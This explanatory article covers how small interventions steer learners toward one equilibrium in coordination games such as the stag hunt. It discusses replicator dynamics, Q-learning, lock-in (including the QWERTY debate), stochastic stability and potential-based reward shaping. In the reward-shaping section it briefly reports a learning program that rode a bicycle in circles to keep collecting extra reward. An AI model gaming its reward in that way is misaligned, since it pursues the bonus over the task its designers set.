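# How small interventions during training steer learners toward one equilibrium or convention

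## Games with several stable outcomes

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each participant's gain depends on the others' choices as well as its own. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and crash if they choose differently. Neither side is better in itself. Drivers keep left in Britain and right in France because other drivers there do.

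Both arrangements are equilibria. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. When a population follows one of several possible equilibria because everyone expects everyone else to, that equilibrium is a convention. Vocabulary is also a convention, because speakers could attach almost any sound to a thing as long as they all attach the same one.

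An outcome that meets Nash's condition would last once a population reached it. Equilibrium selection is the separate question of which such outcome the population reaches. Learners are programs or people whose behaviour changes with the results of past play. The equilibrium they reach depends on the path they take, and something as slight as a starting guess or a short-lived bonus can decide that path. Steering means changing which equilibrium learners reach, intentionally or not. Lock-in occurs when a convention persists after the cause that selected it has gone.

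A game tests steering better when one outcome is better for everyone and another is safer. Choosing which side of the road to drive on is a poor test because people care little which side becomes the convention.

### The stag hunt

The stag hunt story comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Hunters can catch a stag only if each stays at his post, and a hare that runs past will tempt any of them away. Skyrms (2001) assigned payoffs to the two-person version in *The Stag Hunt*, a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. A player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the partner does, while a player who hunts stag gets 4 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 if not.

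| Own choice | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hare | 3 | 3 |

In the stag hunt, each hunter does best by choosing the same prey as their partner. If the partner hunts stag, matching yields a payoff of 4 rather than 3, and if the partner hunts hare, it yields 3 rather than 0. So "both hunt stag" and "both hunt hare" are equilibria, and either can become a whole population's convention.

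Now suppose a hunter meets partners at random, and a share p of them hunt stag. Stag then earns 4p on average while hare still earns 3. Stag is the better choice only when 4p is more than 3, that is, when more than 3/4 of partners hunt stag. This share is the threshold. (At exactly 3/4 a hunter is indifferent, which gives the game a third equilibrium, in which each player hunts stag with probability 3/4. It is unstable, and its main importance is as a boundary.)

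In a 1988 book, the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named two ways of ranking such equilibria. The payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player at least as much as any other equilibrium; here it is stag, at 4 each. In the risk-dominant equilibrium, each player's action is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. Against such a partner, stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 3, so hare is risk-dominant. Harsanyi and Selten's general test multiplies the two players' losses from switching alone at each equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. A hunter who switches alone from stag to hare loses 1, and one who switches alone from hare to stag loses 3, so the products are 1 for stag and 9 for hare.

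The two criteria select different outcomes here, and theorists have disagreed about which should take priority. In 1988 Harsanyi and Selten held that rational players would choose the payoff-dominant outcome, but by 1995 Harsanyi had switched to risk dominance. In the driving game, neither criterion favours one side of the road, because the threshold is 1/2 and both sides have the same payoff.

Skyrms finds a stag hunt in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, where the worst outcome is to row alone. He also derives one from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Suppose that after every round there is a 60% chance of another, and that a player can either always defect or cooperate until the other defects and then retaliate. In total, two retaliators get 7.5 each and two constant defectors get 5 each. When a retaliator meets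 a constant defector, the retaliator gets 4 and the defector gets 7. These are stag-hunt payoffs, with retaliation in the role of hunting stag. Cooperation between retaliators is stable, but so is constant defection, and retaliation does better on average only if the chance that the other player is a retaliator is above 2/3.

### Basins and the replicator equation

To see where a population goes from a given start, one needs a rule for how p changes. The most studied is the replicator equation, which came out of evolutionary biology: an action's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average. In the stag hunt, stag earns 4p and the average hunter earns 4p² + 3(1 − p). The difference between them is (1 − p)(4p − 3), and so

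dp/dt = p(1 − p)(4p − 3).

The first two factors are never negative, so the sign depends only on 4p − 3. The share of stag players rises until everyone hunts stag if it starts above 3/4, and falls until nobody does if it starts below 3/4.

Two populations that both start with mostly stag hunters, one at p = 0.70 and the other at p = 0.80, move in opposite directions. In the first, stag earns 2.8 on average, slightly less than hare, so p begins to fall at a rate of 0.042 per unit of time. In the second, stag earns 3.2, more than hare, so p begins to rise at a rate of 0.032. Solving the equation shows that after three units of time, about 9% of the first population hunts stag, compared with about 94% of the second.

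An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a given learning process ends at that equilibrium. Let p be the share of the population playing stag. Under the replicator equation, hare's basin runs from p = 0 up to 3/4 and stag's from 3/4 up to 1, so a population that starts at a uniformly random point ends at hare three times in four. The population drifts slowly near the threshold. A small gap between p and 3/4 doubles roughly every 0.9 units of time, so a small push can still reverse the direction for a while.

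Far from the threshold, the convention is much harder to change. Skyrms says a population of hare hunters can't get to stag under these dynamics, because when nearly everyone hunts hare, hunting hare has the highest payoff and the population slides back. Occasional random mistakes will eventually carry it across the threshold, but they can also carry it the other way. When mistakes are rare, this population is at the hare equilibrium almost all the time, which makes hare the stochastically stable outcome.

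The equation also assumes random pairing, and its result depends heavily on that assumption. Skyrms describes work with Robin Pemantle in which hunters learn whom to meet, returning more often to partners with whom they have done well. Stag hunters find one another this way, so they may have mostly stag-hunting partners even when they are a minority overall. The 3/4 threshold then applies to the share of stag hunters among the partners a hunter actually meets.

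### Q-learning among other learners

The replicator equation describes a population, whereas reinforcement learners work from their own experience, and the standard simple method is Q-learning. The learner keeps a running estimate, called a Q-value, of the total reward that follows each action in a given situation. It usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, and its exploration rate is how often it tries another.

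In a game that players simply repeat, there is only one situation, and the update has the short form that appears in Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + λ(r − Q(a)).

Here a is the action just taken, r is the reward it brought, and λ is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. The learner moves its old estimate a fraction λ of the way towards the latest reward.

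Suppose λ is 0.1 and a hunter currently rates stag at 3.2 and hare at 3. It hunts stag, its partner doesn't show up, and the reward is 0. The estimate for stag drops to 2.88, below hare, so the hunter switches. One successful hunt would raise the estimate only to 2.992, so stag needs a second success to get ahead again, and a hunter that prefers hare tries stag only when it explores. The 3/4 threshold follows from the same arithmetic. At an estimate of 3, a failed hunt subtracts 3λ and a successful one adds λ, so stag needs three successes for every failure to stay at 3.

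When a single learner in a fixed environment uses Q-learning, its estimates are guaranteed to converge to the true values if it keeps trying every action and lowers λ slowly enough. Claus and Boutilier point out that this guarantee no longer holds when several learners adapt at once. The true value of stag is 4p, and p depends on what the other learners are currently inclined to do, which depends on their own recent luck. Each learner is therefore estimating a value that changes as the others learn, and its own learning changes the values they are estimating. One failed hunt can make a hunter more inclined to choose hare, which makes its next partner's hunt more likely to fail.

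Exploration adds to the difficulty. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, note that if each of n learners explores with probability ε, the probability that at least one is exploring is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ten learners each exploring a tenth of the time, at least one explores in 65% of rounds. A learner that cannot see the others' actions cannot tell a partner's experiment from a real change of policy, and may adapt to the experiment.

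The replicator equation describes such programs fairly well, with a correction. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) collects the relevant theorems. One simple reinforcement rule follows the replicator equation as its steps become very small. A version of Q-learning that explores in proportion to its estimates follows the same equation plus a term that pushes play back towards an even mixture. The 3/4 threshold, which is exact for the replicator equation, is therefore a first approximation for Q-learners.

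### Relative overgeneralisation

Two Q-learners that start with no information at first act more or less at random. During this period, each learns that stag is worth about 2 and hare is worth 3. Both then lean towards hare, which makes stag succeed even less often and reinforces their preference for hare. Each learner's estimates are correct, since stag was the worse choice against the partner it had at the time.

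The general name for this is relative overgeneralisation. Independent learners drift to the safe action because the ambitious one does badly when their partners make mistakes. R. Paul Wiegand coined the term while studying evolutionary algorithms that breed several populations side by side and score each candidate by its average result with members of the others. *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* describes the candidates that win under this scoring as jacks-of-all-trades, which do reasonably well with an average collaborator. They beat candidates that would be superb with the right partner but poor with most.

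Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, give an example in which two players each choose action a, b or c and receive the same reward. They both get 10 if both choose a and nothing if only one does. If neither chooses a, they get between 5 and 7, with 7 when both choose c. Against a partner who picks at random, a averages 3.3, b 3.7 and c 4.3, so the learners tend to settle on c and get 7 instead of the possible 10.

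Wei and Luke add that the problem needs at least three actions per player, which seems to rule out the stag hunt. But in their games both players lose equally when an attempt to coordinate fails, whereas a lone stag hunter gets 0 while the partner hunting hare still gets 3. An example in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) helps show why the number of actions matters when rewards are shared. Two agents earn 3 if both take action A and are penalized 6 if only one does, so A is the better choice once the partner takes it more than 2/5 of the time. With three actions, agents playing at random start by choosing A 1/3 of the time, which is below that threshold. If there were only two actions, they would start at 1/2 and would probably find the good outcome unaided.

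The size of the penalty also matters. In one of Claus and Boutilier's games, a pair of learners earns 10 by matching on either of two risky actions, incurs a penalty for mixing them up, and earns 2 if both take a safe third action. With a penalty of 100, the learners almost always ended at the safe equilibrium. As the penalty shrank towards zero, they reached one of the equilibria worth 10 more often.

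Garrido-Merchán treats relative overgeneralisation as the machine-learning name for a tendency game theorists had already described, in which players settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium. For two actions the match is exact, because the risk-dominant action is the one that does better on average against a partner who acts at random. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) gives the same explanation for a family of even simpler learners, which may end at the safe outcome of a stag hunt because of how much they lose when a partner deviates. More training does not change this, because learners that have settled on hare are already playing their best replies to one another.

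### Three kinds of intervention

An intervention can steer a population toward the stag equilibrium by changing the learners' current state, temporarily changing the payoffs, or changing the learning rule. Each method requires a different kind of access and affects a different part of the calculation above.

An intervention can change the current state without changing the game or the learning rule. Suppose 70 of 100 hunters hunt stag and the rest hunt hare. Without intervention, the population settles on hare. If someone persuades six of the hare hunters to switch, the share hunting stag rises to 0.76, and the population then moves to stag without further help. For Q-learners, the state is the set of Q-values, so starting them with a high estimate for stag has a similar effect.

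Changing the payoffs temporarily moves the threshold. Garrido-Merchán's stag hunt is the same as Skyrms's except that a lone stag hunter gets 1 instead of 0, which lowers the threshold from 3/4 to 2/3. A population with a stag share of 0.70 would move towards hare under the original payoffs, but now it moves towards stag. Under the replicator equation, the share passes 0.75 after about 1.5 units of time, and the extra payoff can then stop. If it stops earlier, say at a share of 0.73, the original threshold applies again and the population returns to hare. In machine learning, this is usually done through reward shaping, which adds extra reward during training to guide what a program learns. Garrido-Merchán warns that shaping terms that depend on other agents' actions generally change the equilibria, so the learners may be solving a different game from the one the designer intended.

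Changing the learning rule alters how learners respond to the same experience. Lenient learners, for instance, ignore some of the low rewards caused by a partner's mistakes. Panait, Tuyls and Luke (2008), in *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners*, extended the replicator equations to cover them. In a simple version, every hunter judges stag by the better of two attempts. At least one attempt succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)², so stag's expected payoff, four times that probability, exceeds hare's 3 once p passes 1/2. This doubles stag's basin of attraction without changing the game's payoffs. Wei and Luke discuss a weakness of this approach, which is that when rewards are noisy, a learner that focuses on its best results will also favour actions that were merely lucky. Their algorithm therefore begins lenient and gradually shifts towards plain averages.

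Changing the update rule can even eliminate an equilibrium's basin of attraction. *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games* (2026) has two hunters adjust a continuous degree of commitment to the stag. When each followed the gradient of its own payoff, the pair reached stag from 36 of 81 starting points and hare from the other 45. A modified update, which rescales the steps according to the players' current levels of commitment, reached stag from all 81. Hare was still an equilibrium of the game, but it was unstable under the new rule.

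Changing a single training setting is sometimes enough to determine which equilibrium learners reach. In a stag hunt played over many steps, *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) varied how risk-averse the learners were. The less risk-averse learners settled on stag, with team returns near 60, and the most risk-averse settled on hare, with returns near 20. The experimenters then paired the trained agents with partners whose behaviour they had disturbed. As the disturbance grew, the stag hunters' returns fell sharply, while the hare hunters' returns hardly changed. Steering learners to the better outcome therefore also exposes them to one another's failures, though this isn't apparent while everyone cooperates.

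Whether any of these interventions counts as small depends on how far the population is from the threshold. When the share of stag hunters is 0.70, converting six hare hunters in a hundred is enough to move the whole population to stag. At 0.40, the same six conversions raise the share to 0.46, and the population still returns to hare. If nobody hunts stag, 76 conversions are needed. Accidental changes can also decide the outcome. If 76 in a hundred hunt stag and two of them switch to hare, everyone else eventually switches too.

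## Why an early push lasts, and when noise undoes it

An early push can succeed where the same push would fail later. Economists encountered this in markets with increasing returns, where a product becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Alfred Marshall saw that one firm would end up with the whole of such a market, but he could predict only that it would be the one that got off to a good start.

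### Increasing returns

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983 working paper; published version 1989) starts with the choice of which side of the road to drive on. On an island where cars have just arrived, something as trivial as a dog running into the road could decide it.

His model replaces the sides of the road with two technologies, A and B. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes one permanent choice. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article by Puffert, gives payoffs for a simple version: a buyer gets 10 from the preferred technology or 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier buyer of the one chosen. While A and B are roughly level, everyone buys their favourite, so A's lead rises and falls like a running tally of coin tosses. Once A is more than 20 buyers ahead, its popularity outweighs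 the two-point difference in taste, and even people who prefer B buy A, so nobody buys B again.

From a level start, lock-in takes 441 buyers on average, and each technology wins half the time. Giving A one extra adopter at any time before lock-in raises its chance of winning by 1/42, or about 2.4 percentage points. An extra adopter after lock-in has no effect. Five extra adopters at the start raise A's chance to 62%.

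Reversing the outcome gets more expensive the longer it has stood. Winning back the buyers who prefer B takes a subsidy of slightly more than 0.1 per buyer when A leads by 21, and more than 8 when A leads by 100. Arthur concludes that a government trying to keep two such technologies in use has little room for error, because a small subsidy does nothing and a large one drives out the leader. If returns diminish instead, a technology becomes less attractive as it becomes more popular, so buyers drift back towards whichever technology is behind, and the market splits evenly regardless of the order in which they arrived.

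The winner can also be the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, all buyers have the same tastes. A is worth 10 to a buyer plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A, and B is worth 4 plus 0.3 for each earlier adopter of B. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next, and nobody ever tries B, although after 90 adoptions B would be worth 31 and A only 19. Someone who wanted B to win could compensate its first buyers for the value they gave up by not choosing A. If nobody had adopted either technology yet, this would cost a total of 63 across 20 buyers, after which B would need no more help. If 50 people already had A, it would cost about 207 across 37 buyers.

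### The urn, and learning rates that fall

In Arthur's market, a free adopter is worth the same at any point before lock-in and nothing afterwards. In many learning processes, though, the value of a push declines gradually. The standard model of this decline is the Pólya urn, which *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) applies to the history of keyboards.

The urn starts with one red ball and one blue. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. At any point, red's expected final share equals its current share. Suppose an outsider adds one extra red ball when the urn is evenly split. Without that ball, red's expected final share and its chance of ending with the majority would both be 50%.

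| Draws so far | Balls in the urn | Red's expected final share with the extra ball | Red's chance of a final majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 60.0% | 69% |
| 20 | 22 | 52.2% | 58% |
| 200 | 202 | 50.2% | 53% |

Measured by the expected share, the extra ball after draw 2 has about 40 times the effect of the one after draw 200.

In this simple urn, red's share can settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Conventions are more extreme, because when hunters expect most others to hunt hare, all of them hunt hare rather than a matching proportion. David cites a theorem by Arthur and two co-authors about urns in which a colour's advantage grows with its lead. In these urns, one colour's share tends to 1 with certainty, but nobody can predict which colour it will be.

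Red's share of the urn changes in the same way as a Q-learner's estimate with a falling learning rate. If the urn holds T balls, the next draw moves red's share a fraction 1/(T + 1) of the way towards 1 or 0, which is the Q-learning update with λ = 1/(T + 1).

Suppose a hunter starts by rating stag at 3.2 and treats this as one observation, so that λ is 1/2 on the first stag hunt and 1/201 on the 200th. A failure on the first hunt cuts the estimate to 1.6, well below hare's 3, and the hunter switches to hare. If the estimate is still 3.2 at the 200th hunt, a failure lowers it only to 3.18 and the hunter keeps hunting stag. With λ fixed at 0.1, the starting estimate has less than 1% of the weight after 44 hunts. A push to such a learner lasts only if its partners have meanwhile changed their behavior, so that its new experience supports the new choice.

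### Was QWERTY the wrong keyboard?

David's article made the typewriter keyboard the best-known example of lock-in. Christopher Latham Sholes applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, and he spent years rearranging the keys to reduce the problem. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Competitors had machines without typebars, and some of these came with the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row had ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was standardising on QWERTY.

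David attributes this to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s. Its teachers adapted it to the Remington from the start. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and learners wanted to train on the machines that offices had, so each new QWERTY typist or machine made QWERTY a slightly better choice for the next person. Manufacturers adapted to the typists because they could change a keyboard cheaply, while typists could not easily retrain. By then better machines were removing the mechanical reason for the layout.

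David went further and called QWERTY "the wrong system". August Dvorak had patented a rival layout in the 1930s, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s indicated that switching to it would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) replied in *The Fable of the Keys* that there was "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior.

They summarised their case in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). The Navy had compared the Dvorak typists' first and last tests, but for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the early tests alone cut that group's measured improvement by almost half. Dvorak owned the patent and was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies. According to a later investigator, Earle Strong, he also ran the experiment himself. In Strong's own test for the federal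 government in the 1950s, ten typists training four hours a day needed well over 25 days to regain their QWERTY speed on Dvorak. After that, they improved less with further practice than a matched group who stayed with QWERTY.

This is strong evidence against the Navy's figures, but it doesn't refute David's account of how QWERTY won. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never dealt with the role of independent typing teachers. They suggested that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but didn't show that any did so at the time. Puffert also quotes an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives. The studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put the gap at 2% to 6%. Puffert accepts their conclusion that switching would cost more than it gained.

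Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, dispute that the QWERTY layout was an accident. They report that typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* would make neighbouring typebars strike in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. QWERTY was therefore an excellent solution for Sholes's machine. Galbraith and Kay argue from this that it should no longer be used as an example of path dependence, and they suggest other explanations for its survival. But QWERTY's survival beyond that machine is still lock-in in the sense used here, which requires only that the original cause has gone.

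Railway gauges are a less disputed case. Over half of the world's railways use the standard gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, which Puffert traces to the coal tramways near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson had worked. Stephenson used it again for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for others. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Many engineers today would prefer a broader gauge but don't think the gain would justify the cost of conversion.

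Liebowitz and Margolis also object more generally that people can see a bad lock-in coming and profit from preventing it. In the example where B is better in the long run, a company that owned B could sell it at a loss to the first 20 buyers and raise the price later. Puffert replies that in the historical cases nobody knew the payoffs early enough. The objection is more relevant to deliberate steering, since a designer who trains learners in a known game has the payoff table in advance.

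### Counting mistakes

Noise matters less and less in both of these models, because Arthur's buyers never reconsider and each new ball in the urn counts for less than the one before. But if learners keep making mistakes at a constant rate, enough of them will eventually err at once to overturn any convention.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced stochastic stability in 1990 to work out which equilibria such a population spends its time in. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993), Mailath, Kandori and Rob developed the idea for populations that play a game repeatedly, as did Young in a separate paper that year. They count the mistakes needed to move from each equilibrium to the others.

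Suppose there are 20 hunters. In each round, every hunter intends to hunt whichever animal would have been the better choice against the previous round's mix, but hunts the other by mistake with probability 0.05. If everyone intends to hunt stag and five err, the stag share is 3/4 and the two animals are equally good choices; assume that the old convention survives such ties. If six err, the share is 0.70, hare becomes the better choice, and everyone intends to hunt it in the next round. The chance of six or more mistakes in a round is about 3 in 10,000. To get from all-hare to all-stag, at least 16 hunters must err at once, which has a chance of about 6 in 10¹⁸.

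A population steered to stag therefore stays there for about 3,000 rounds on average, then falls to hare and remains there longer than any experiment could last. In the long run, it spends about one round in 50 trillion at stag.

The method makes sharp predictions by letting mistakes become rare. If the mistake rate is ε, the chance of leaving stag shrinks roughly like ε⁶ and the chance of leaving hare roughly like ε¹⁶. The chance of leaving hare divided by the chance of leaving stag therefore shrinks like ε¹⁰, so as ε approaches zero, the share of time the population spends at hare approaches 100%. In games with two actions, the same reasoning always leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium, because it has the larger basin and so takes more mistakes to leave.

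### How long the push survives

When mistakes are rare, it is more certain that the population will eventually settle on hare, but it takes longer to do so. Larger populations also take longer, because a quarter of their members must make a mistake in the same round.

| Hunters | Mistake rate | Average time before all-stag collapses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 3,000 rounds |
| 20 | 1% | 29 million rounds |
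| 100 | 5% | 370 billion rounds |

So the push is permanent in practice for 100 hunters who meet at random, even though stag is not stochastically stable. Behavior in the limit poorly predicts what a training run of a million rounds will produce.

This changes if hunters meet only their neighbours. In 1993 the economist Glenn Ellison showed that when players interact locally, a population can reach the risk-dominant convention quickly, and that the wait need not grow with the population. If the hunters stand in a circle and each meets only the two beside them, hunting stag is the better choice only when both neighbours hunt it, because one out of two is below the required 3/4. If two adjacent hunters switch to hare by mistake, each gives the other a reason to stay with hare, and the hunters on either side of them switch too. Hare then spreads around the circle in both directions. A group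 of stag hunters among hare hunters can't spread like this, because the hunters at its edges each have a hare-hunting neighbour and so switch to hare.

In a circle of 20 with a 5% mistake rate, some pair of neighbors errs together about once every 21 rounds, while the randomly matched population lasts 3,000 rounds. In a circle of 100, a pair errs together about once every five rounds. How long a push lasts can therefore depend far more on who meets whom than on how many hunters it converted.

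Noisy learning also shortens the wait. The hunters above always identify the better choice and err only when they act. Among Q-learners with a fixed learning rate, one failed hunt can lead to the next, so a single mistake, rather than six at once, may start a drift out of the basin. The figure of 3,000 rounds is therefore not a safe estimate for Q-learners, and models with noisy learning don't always select the same equilibrium either.

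### What if mistakes are rarer at stag?

Counting mistakes predicts well only if mistakes are about equally likely everywhere. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, objected that there is no good reason to assume this. Economists usually interpreted the mistakes as experiments, and people who already get the highest payoff have little reason to experiment, while people stuck in the worse convention might experiment often to find something better.

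In their example game, the efficient equilibrium has a payoff of 8 and the safer one has a payoff of 6. If mistakes are equally likely near both, the model predicts the safer equilibrium. But if the mistake rate is ε near the safer equilibrium and ε^a near the efficient one, the model predicts the efficient equilibrium in a large population when a exceeds 3/2.

In the stag hunt, the corresponding figure is 3, because leaving hare takes three times as many mistakes as leaving stag. Suppose 20 hunters make mistakes 5% of the time when most hunt hare, and 5% cubed, or 1 in 8,000, when most hunt stag. The population then spends about 98% of its time at stag. A smaller difference can still make a push last much longer, even though hare wins in the end. If hunters at stag err one-tenth as often as hunters at hare, all-stag survives for nearly two billion rounds on average instead of 3,000.

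Bergin and Lipman proved a much more general result. For any long-run outcome that is possible without mistakes, some set of small mistake rates makes the population spend nearly all its time at that outcome. This includes any strict equilibrium, meaning one where each player would lose by switching alone. They argue that the prediction comes from an assumption about mistakes, so economists need a theory of why people make them. They don't claim that the mistake rates in their result are realistic.

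In a 2002 paper, Eric van Damme and Jörgen Weibull let players reduce their own mistake rates by giving up some payoff. The rates then differ from one state to another, but they shrink at comparable speeds, so the risk-dominant equilibrium still prevails in games with two actions. Lawrence Blume found in 2003 that it also prevails when the chance of a mistake depends only on how much payoff the player loses by making it.

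The disagreement is over whether people make fewer mistakes when they are doing well or when they would lose more by making one. In the stag hunt, these two assumptions favour different equilibria. Hunters do best when everyone hunts stag, so the first assumption favours Bergin and Lipman's reversal. But a lone mistake lowers a hunter's payoff by only 1 when everyone hunts stag, compared with 3 when everyone hunts hare. If larger losses make mistakes rarer, hare is even harder to leave than the simple count implies. People who train artificial learners set the exploration rule, so they can decide which assumption holds in their own system.

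### Changing attitudes to risk

Another way to stop noise from undoing a push is to change which outcome the noise favours. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, November 2026) analyses what happens when a planner makes some of the population more willing to take risks.

They give each agent a risk parameter β and assume that it values an uncertain payoff Z at (1/β) log E[exp(βZ)], where E stands for the average. At β = 0 this is the ordinary average. With a positive β the agent gives extra weight to the good outcomes, and with a negative β to the bad ones. In the stag hunt, an agent with parameter β prefers stag once the share of stag hunters exceeds

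τ(β) = (exp(3β) − 1) / (exp(4β) − 1).

The threshold is 3/4 at β = 0, as before. It falls to 1/2 at about β = 0.61, to 1/4 at about 1.37 and to 0.135 at β = 2.

If everyone's threshold is already below 1/2, the planner needs to do nothing, because stag is then risk-dominant and mistakes favour it. Ordinary risk-neutral hunters would have such a threshold if a lone stag hunter got more than 2 instead of 0. If the common threshold τ is above 1/2, the planner must change more than 2τ − 1 of the population. Once the changed agents, a share s, all hunt stag, mistakes by another τ − s of the population are enough to make the rest hunt stag too. When everyone hunts stag, mistakes by 1 − τ of the population are enough to make the unchanged agents quit. Stag has the advantage when τ − s is less than 1 − τ, which means that s exceeds 2τ − 1.

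In the stag hunt, the planner must make more than half of the hunters more risk-seeking. Changing fewer hunters by a larger amount does not work, because the unchanged hunters still have to cross their own threshold. The changed hunters' new threshold must also be below 1/2 however many the planner changes, and below about 1/4 if the planner changes only slightly more than half. Adding new risk-seeking hunters is less efficient than changing existing ones, because newcomers enlarge the population that has to be won over. In the stag hunt, the planner would have to add more newcomers than there were original hunters. In Mohammadi and colleagues' own example, where the threshold is 2/3, changing 34 agents out of 100 is enough, and so is adding 51.

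Stopping partway can leave the population worse off than doing nothing. With a moderate share of changed agents there is a third stable outcome, in which they hunt stag and everyone else hunts hare. To compare three outcomes, Young's method adds up the mistakes needed to reach each one from the other two, by the cheapest combination of routes, and the lowest total wins. Here are the totals for 101 hunters when the planner raises β from 0 to 2 for some of them (an odd number of hunters avoids ties):

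| Outcome | Total with 40 changed | Total with 51 changed |
|---|---|---|
| All hunt hare | 53 | 63 |
| Split | 40 | 40 |
| All hunt stag | 50 | 39 |

With 40 hunters changed, the split wins. The changed hunters then get about 1.6 on average and the others get 3, so the population average is about 2.4, down from the 3 everyone got at the start. With 51 changed, all-stag wins by a margin of one mistake.

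However, that victory may never arrive. Mohammadi and colleagues analyse only the limit of rare mistakes and leave waiting times for future work. Suppose the 101 hunters all move at once and err 5% of the time, as in the earlier examples, and the planner has changed 51 of them. Starting from all-hare, the population reaches the split after about 2,000 rounds. It then moves to all-stag only if at least 25 of the 50 unchanged hunters make a mistake in the same round, which happens about once in 10²⁰ rounds. Until then, the average payoff is about 2.5. To get the benefit within a realistic time, the planner would also have to move some unchanged hunters to stag directly, and 25 would be enough.

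## Reward shaping and starting beliefs

Someone training a group of learners can usually steer them by simpler means than changing their attitudes to risk, such as adding to the rewards during training or choosing the learners' initial Q-values. For an important class of added rewards, the two methods are equivalent.

Adding reward is risky because a learner may pursue the extra reward instead of the task. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a 1998 experiment in which a program learning to ride a bicycle got extra reward for progress towards a goal. The program learned to ride in circles and collect that reward repeatedly.

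### Potential-based shaping

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives each state s of the environment a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for more promising states. A learner that moves from state s to state s′ then receives an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The learner usually gets a bonus for moving to a more promising state and loses it by moving back.

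Suppose a learner passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its total extra reward, discounted to the start, is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with a term in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels with a term in the third, and so on, leaving only −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the learner started, so riding in circles earns it no extra shaping reward.

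Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, used this sum to show that such shaping leaves a game's equilibria unchanged, however many players receive the extra reward. If one player considers switching strategies while the others keep theirs, shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from that player's return whether it switches or stays, so the gain or loss from switching is the same as in the original game.

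Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved this independently and added a converse. If an extra reward depends only on the states before and after a move but doesn't have the potential form, it changes the equilibria of at least one game. They also let each player have a different potential.

The cancellation can fail when a game ends, because no later step subtracts the last potential. The standard remedy is to set the potential of every final state to zero. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this includes the state in which a training program cuts an episode short after a fixed number of steps. Otherwise the learner keeps a bonus for ending in a state with high potential.

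### Why shaping amounts to a starting belief

In a game with several states, Q-learning updates its estimates by the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + λ(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, compared two learners that use this rule. One receives the shaping reward. The other receives no extra reward, but its Q-values start higher by Φ(s) in each state s.

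The unshaped learner's estimate for the next state is higher by Φ(s′), which adds γΦ(s′) to the bracket, and its estimate for the current state is higher by Φ(s), which subtracts Φ(s). The net difference, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), equals the extra reward the shaped learner receives. If both learners have the same experience, they therefore change their estimates by the same amount, and the gap between them stays at Φ(s) after every update.

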